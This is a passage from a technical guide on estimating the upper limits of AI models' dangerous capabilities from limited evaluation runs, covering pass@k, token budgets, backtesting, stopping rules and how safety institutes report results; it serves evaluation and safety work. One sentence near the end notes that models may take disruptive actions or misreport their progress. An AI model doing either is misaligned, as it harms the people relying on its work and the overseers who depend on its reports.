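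Let F(L) be the chance that a run solves a particular task within L tokens. Then the chance that at least one of k runs of that length succeeds is

1 − (1 − F(L))^k,

and averaging this over the tasks gives pass@k for runs of length L. Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs of up to 50 million tokens at one task, and three succeed, after 7 million, 18 million and 41 million tokens. The table shows the estimated results of spending 100 million tokens in different ways.

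| Limit per run | Number of runs | Estimated p per run | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 million | 5 | 20% | 67% |
| 50 million | 2 | 30% | 51% |

The zero in the top row is only an estimate, since ten failures are consistent with a p of up to 26%. The other rows are about as uncertain, so the evaluator would need more runs, or pooled results from similar tasks, before choosing between limits of 10 million and 20 million. The ten runs provide no information about a limit of 500 million.

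When runs have different limits, a run that stopped at a lower limit should not be counted as a failure at a higher one. Suppose ten more runs have a limit of 10 million tokens, and one succeeds. The total is now 4 successes in 20 runs, but a success rate of 20% would be wrong for either length, because the nine that stopped without success might have succeeded later. Of all 20 runs, 18 were still unsuccessful at 10 million tokens. Nine of those continued, and seven of the nine had still not succeeded at 50 million. The estimated chance that a run of 50 million fails is therefore 18/20 × 7/9 = 0.7, which gives a p of 30%. Medical researchers use the same method when patients leave a trial before it ends. It does not apply to runs in which the model gave up by itself, because a higher limit would not have changed those.

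The token limit that uses the fewest tokens per success is not always the most informative. AISI and Irregular suggest calculating tokens per success at each limit. This figure usually falls at first, then rises as runs continue with no hope of success. In the original ten runs, it is about 92 million with a limit of 20 million tokens, and 138 million with a limit of 50 million. The lower limit suits an attacker who wants to solve this task cheaply. But across many tasks, the limit with the fewest tokens per success could exclude the tasks that models solve only late in a run, which matter most for estimating the ceiling.

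The evaluator should repeat the exercise with several scaffolds and, where possible, a fine-tuned model, and fit a separate curve to each, because pooling the counts would produce an average that describes none of them. If one scaffold always solves a task and another never does, the pooled p is 50%, although an attacker with the better scaffold would need only one attempt. A practical approach is to make a few long runs with each set-up, then more with the most promising set-ups. AISI recommends adding runs where the results are still uncertain instead of fixing the number in advance, which matters more as each run becomes more expensive.

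AISI is also trying to define the smallest budget that gives an informative result, by checking whether a model solves additional tasks as the budget grows. It is not yet known whether short runs can predict the results of long ones. In the opening example they could not, unless the short runs recorded partial progress, such as milestones passed, that an evaluator could link to later success.

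## Testing the forecast and reporting it

An evaluator can backtest a forecasting method on an existing record by hiding the later part, forecasting it from the earlier part and comparing the forecast with what happened.

### How to run a backtest

An evaluator can test a forecast of further runs by hiding whole runs, and a forecast of longer runs by cutting each run short. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a test of how well language models forecast longer runs. The researchers cut each run after 5, 10, 15 or 20% of its budget and ask the models for a range of forecasts of the best result the run will have reached at later points. They compare these forecasts with a baseline that assumes the run never improves on its best result at the cut. They also remove task names, which makes it harder for the models to recall known results.

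Two of the researchers' choices would not suit a safety test. They leave runs that stop improving after the cut out of the main score, although they report those runs separately, and they drop forecasts that stray too far outside the range already observed. An evaluator should keep both, because flat runs expose methods that always predict a rise, and a backtest should reveal when a method makes wild forecasts.

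For example, suppose the evaluator hides ten of the 20 runs in the invented record. Averaged over every way of choosing the ten, the visible runs contain 41 findings, including about 26 singletons and 9 doubletons, and the hidden runs add 19 more. The table shows each method's forecast from those averages.

| Method | New findings in the hidden ten runs | Total after 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing more turns up | 0 | 41 |
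| Assume the discovery rate stays the same | 26 | about 2,600 |
| Good-Toulmin | 19 | no usable forecast |
| Chao | 17 | 74 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 17 | 70 |
| Logarithmic | 20 | 207 |
| Power law | 22 | 724 |
| Actual | 19 | unknown |

All five real methods come within about three findings of the actual number and easily beat both simple assumptions. A single split can't rank them, because the number of new findings in the hidden half typically varies by about three from one split to another, even if findings turn up independently. Repeating the split many times helps less than it seems, since every split reuses the same 20 runs. Jones and colleagues had enough queries to divide them into separate groups, so each test used fresh data.

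### Scoring the forecasts

The evaluator should record the size of the errors, how often the intervals contained the true value, and how often the forecast was too low. Jones and colleagues measure errors both as plain differences and in powers of ten. If the true risk is 0.1% and the forecast is 0.001%, the plain difference is less than 0.1 percentage points, but the forecast is a hundred times too low, which is an error of two powers of ten.

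Checking intervals takes many tests, because a method whose 95% intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time will still pass five independent tests in a row about a third of the time. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, simulated a model much like those used for pass@k and found that its 94% intervals contained the true value about 80% of the time.

The true value against which a backtest checks a forecast can also be uncertain. On competitive programming, the beta-binomial model forecast that 72% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. That is very close to the 71% calculated from the full record, but less close to the 68% that results from allowing the unsolved problems a small chance of success. Singh and Singh conclude that the forecast looked accurate partly because those problems were treated as impossible.

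A forecast can also be scored by the decisions it leads to. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model would write more effective attack prompts for a fixed budget. Using the forecasts, they picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the same one. When the choice mattered because the two results differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

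### Twice the effort and a hundred times the effort

The last column of the backtest table shows that a short test proves little about a long forecast. The four methods that give a usable forecast for 1,000 runs predicted ten hidden runs almost equally well, but their totals for 1,000 runs differ by a factor of ten.

For example, a finding that turns up in one run out of 1,000 has a 1% chance of appearing at least once in ten hidden runs, so it hardly affects the backtest, but it has a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs. If a program contains hundreds of such findings, they will dominate the long forecast even though they barely affected the short one.

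Kazdan and colleagues note that even with 10,000 attempts per task, they could not measure success probabilities below about one in 10,000, which limits how far they can test any forecast. When Jones and colleagues compared attack models, their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the excess grew as the forecasts reached further.

An evaluator who wants to forecast ten times the effort should therefore hide nine tenths of the record. With 20 runs, that leaves two, which is too few to fit anything. It is more practical to test at several distances, such as 1.5, 2 and 4 times the visible effort, and report how the error changes. Liyanage and colleagues similarly ask how well a tester can predict the discovery rate in fuzzing as the forecast reaches further ahead.

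Evaluators should also check whether estimated totals stay stable as runs accumulate. In the invented record, Chao's lower bound rises from 74 after ten runs to 96 after all 20, and the Goel-Okumoto ceiling rises from 70 to 84. The rise does not contradict a lower bound, but an evaluator who had taken 74 as the total after ten runs would have been wrong. For most real programs nobody knows the true total, so a backtest cannot confirm that an estimated total is correct. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) notes that analysing a real program's code cannot establish how much of it a fuzzer could reach, and proposes a study of how far testers can trust species estimators for this purpose.

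### Allowing for the cost of underestimates

If a forecast of a dangerous capability is too low, a company may release a model without the safeguards it needs. If the company has published the model's weights, it cannot take them back. A forecast that is too high leads to unnecessary safeguards or delay, which do harm but are usually easier to reverse.

An evaluator can build this difference into the forecast. Suppose each finding that the forecast misses costs c times as much as each finding that it wrongly adds. Raising the forecast by one saves c if the true number is higher and costs 1 if it is lower. The two balance when the chance that the true number is lower equals

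c/(c + 1).

If underestimates are nine times as harmful as overestimates, the evaluator should plan for a number that has a 90% chance of being high enough. The forecast for the next 20 runs of the invented record is 22, with a standard error of up to about 9, which makes that number about 34. The report should give both 22 and 34, because a reader who sees only 34 cannot tell how much was added for caution. The margin covers only chance variation, not the error from using a formula with the wrong shape.

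### Choosing a method

The form of the record rules out most methods before any fitting begins.

| What the evaluator has | Suitable method | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Several attempts at each of a fixed list of tasks | Direct pass@k up to the number of attempts made, then a beta-binomial forecast | Many tasks with no successes; one task far harder than the rest; different fitted shapes that disagree |
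| Repeated runs of the same open-ended search | Good-Toulmin up to twice the runs, smoothing a little beyond that, Chao for a lower bound | Unchecked singletons; runs that share information; forecasts that change greatly with the settings |
| Two different searches of the same target | Chapman's estimate of the total | Very small overlap; both searches finding the same easy bugs; repairs between searches |
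| Only a running total | Several growth models, for a short distance | A discovery rate that rises; a ceiling that keeps moving up; curves that fit equally well and then separate |

An evaluator should use the most detailed record available. They could also fit a growth model to the 20-run record, but this would discard the information about which findings recurred, which is the best evidence about what the runs missed.

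For a fixed set of tasks, more attempts do not correct a wrong assumption about difficulty. Kazdan and colleagues show that with more attempts, their fit converges to the Beta distribution that best matches the tasks, but its forecast can still be wrong. A simple check is to compare the fitted and recorded numbers of tasks with no successes, one success, two successes and so on. If the fit implies 53 tasks with exactly one success and the record has 15, the evaluator should not use the fit to forecast results for many more attempts. A good match is necessary but not sufficient, as the limits on fixed numbers of attempts show.

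For open-ended searches, the evaluator should check whether the search changes while it runs. Böhme and colleagues found that standard estimators systematically understate the remaining risk when a fuzzer builds on its earlier discoveries. An engineer who stopped once the estimated risk looked acceptable might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level. An AI agent that keeps notes between sessions could cause the same error.

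### When to stop

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that ranking models, selecting one and testing during development need different amounts of data, so the rule for when to stop testing should depend on the purpose. A rule that works for estimating an average score can be wrong for estimating the upper limit of a capability.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool designed mainly for average scores. During a test, optstop calculates a credible interval for each task and group of tasks, which is a range that should contain the model's true success rate with a chosen probability. It stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide, or when further results barely narrow it. Pilditch tried it on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, with about 2,000 planned trials each.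 It would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

When successes are rare, a short run of failures produces a narrow interval, which can make optstop stop too early. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop. None of the nine main tests triggered this safeguard, since the lowest success rate was about 5%. In a separate simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, Pilditch set the safeguard to apply below an estimated 10% instead. Optstop then continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%, whereas without the safeguard it stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. The default 1% threshold might not have prevented that early stop, because the estimate was above it.

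Even so, optstop cannot show what a persistent attacker would achieve. An interval from zero to 1% is narrow enough to satisfy the stricter rule, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at a task with p = 1% will almost certainly succeed. The tool's model for groups of pass-or-fail tasks also keeps every task's fitted p above about 0.25%, to avoid numerical problems. This barely affects an average, but a task with p = 0.25% has a 92% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. A pass@1,000 forecast based on the fitted values would therefore count impossible tasks as likely successes.

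AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to its testing software, lists another common practice, skipping the remaining repeats of a task after consistent results. If the aim is to forecast pass@k, this is reasonable after a run of successes, but after a run of failures it removes the attempts that matter most. With p = 10%, a model fails its first five attempts at a task 59% of the time.

An evaluator can safely try a stopping rule in what AISI calls shadow mode, where the full test runs as planned and the tool records when it would have stopped. The evaluator can then backtest the rule against the complete record.

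Stopping because the curve looks flat is riskier than using any of these rules. In the invented record, the expected number of new findings is 1.5 per run. If findings turn up independently, two runs in a row will both be empty 5% of the time. But if one run in ten yields 15 new findings and the rest yield none, the average is the same, yet ten runs in a row will be empty 35% of the time. Estimates of the rate can be just as misleading. In *STADS*, one measure of a fuzzer's discovery probability changed by orders of magnitude within seconds, so stopping at the first low reading would often have meant stopping because of chance.

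Experience with older models can mislead too. AISI reports that until recently many models levelled off early on cyber tasks, and a larger budget rarely changed the result. Since November 2025 it has found models that make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A budget that suited older models could therefore hide much of what a newer one can do. McFadyen and colleagues likewise warn that small gains from extra tokens in their tests reflect the test set-up, and that other tools or scaffolds might produce larger gains.

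A better stopping rule uses a quantity chosen before the first run. For example, the evaluator might decide to stop once the forecast for the next 20 runs falls below five findings. The invented search would continue under this rule because its forecast is 22. If the money runs out first, the evaluator should report that as the reason for stopping.

### A model report

Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators state exactly what they measured and how they sampled it, then give the range that the data support without a fitted model, and present any fitted forecast as conditional on its assumptions, along with its results on hidden data. A report on the 20-run record could follow the same order:

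> In 20 independent runs with the same prompt, tools and token limit, the model made 60 distinct, verified findings in this codebase, 30 of which appeared in only one run. Twenty more such runs would produce about 22 new findings, with a standard error of up to 9. In a backtest that hid half of the runs, the same method forecast an average of 19 new findings, and the hidden runs produced 19. With unlimited runs, this set-up would produce an estimated total of at least 96 findings (95% interval 74 to 149), but the data do not give an upper limit on the total. After 200 runs, the total could be anywhere from 84 to 190, depending on the growth formula. The backtest covers only a doubling of the number of runs, so it cannot show which formula is right. The testers did not try longer runs, other scaffolds or fine-tuning, so they have not established an upper limit on what the model could find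 with better elicitation.

The low end of the range is probably too low, because the Goel-Okumoto ceiling of 84 is below the estimated minimum of 96. This isn't proof, since the interval around 96 starts at 74, but an evaluator should report the conflict rather than present 84 as a reassuring possibility. The range is also not a confidence interval, because it covers only three formulas and a fourth could give a ceiling outside it.

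A full report would add the model version, the exact prompt and limits, the rules for merging duplicates and the reason for stopping. It should also include the table of findings by run, so that others can apply their own methods.

### Severity and count

Finding a hundred ways to crash a program may be less worrying than finding one way to take control of it remotely. Several minor flaws can also combine into a serious attack, so the number of findings can overstate or understate the danger.

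One response is to forecast severe findings separately, but the counts soon become too small for a stable forecast. Suppose 4 of the 60 findings are severe, 3 of them singletons and 1 a doubleton. The Good-Toulmin forecast is 2 more in the next 20 runs, and Chao's formula gives an estimate of about 4 still unseen. If one of those singletons had turned up in a second run, the forecast would drop to 0 and Chao's estimate to about 1.

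An evaluator can also estimate the chance that the unseen findings include a severe one. If 1% of new findings are severe, the 24 unseen findings implied by a total of 84 have a 21% chance of including at least one severe finding. The 130 implied by a total of 190 have a 73% chance. This assumes that rare findings are as likely to be severe as common ones, which the evaluator would have to check.

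Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, set counts aside and use the most severe danger that any test detects. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that tests never report a danger beyond the model's real level, Y. If r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at severity u, the chance that the worst danger detected is no higher than y is

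exp(−∫ r(u) du),

with the integral taken from y to Y.

Suppose a model can reach level 8 and r is 1 at every level. The tests then have an 86% chance of detecting a danger of at least level 6, and the worst danger they detect is on average about one level below the model's true maximum. If there are no tests above level 6, the average shortfall is about three levels, and adding tests at or below level 6 cannot reduce it below two. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the effort between tests close to the highest level detected so far and tests for much more severe dangers. Real dangers do not fit neatly on one scale, but the calculation shows why finding many minor dangers provides little reassurance about major ones.

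### What evaluators publish now

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass rates, including pass@k, as the main statistics the institute reports from pre-release tests. It warns that two models with similar pass rates can differ in safety, for instance because one is more likely to take disruptive actions or misreport its progress.

AISI's reports on its simulated networks give the number of attempts and the token limit. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and reports which tasks they succeed on, and how reliably, at each budget. Readers can then distinguish a weak model from a test that stopped too soon. At least one of its published figures, the 14-hour time horizon, is an extrapolation. Forecasting the results of high-budget runs from low-budget ones is still under development, and AISI lists whether this can work as an open question.

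To interpret a score at maximum reasoning effort that OpenAI calls an upper bound, readers also need to know how many attempts the model had, its token limit and which tools it could use.

Thresholds need the same details. Bova and colleagues describe safety policies in which developers name capabilities that they would consider too dangerous to release or develop further. If such a policy set its threshold as a number of findings in the invented codebase, the model would already have crossed a threshold of 50. It has not crossed 80, but the short-range forecast is 82 findings after 40 runs, so an attacker with twice the evaluator's budget would probably cross it. Whether the model would cross a threshold of 150 by 200 runs depends on the formula. An evaluator can test a threshold of "80 findings within 40 runs of 50 million tokens each", but if the policy gives only the number of findings,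 people can dispute whether the model has crossed the threshold in all three cases.
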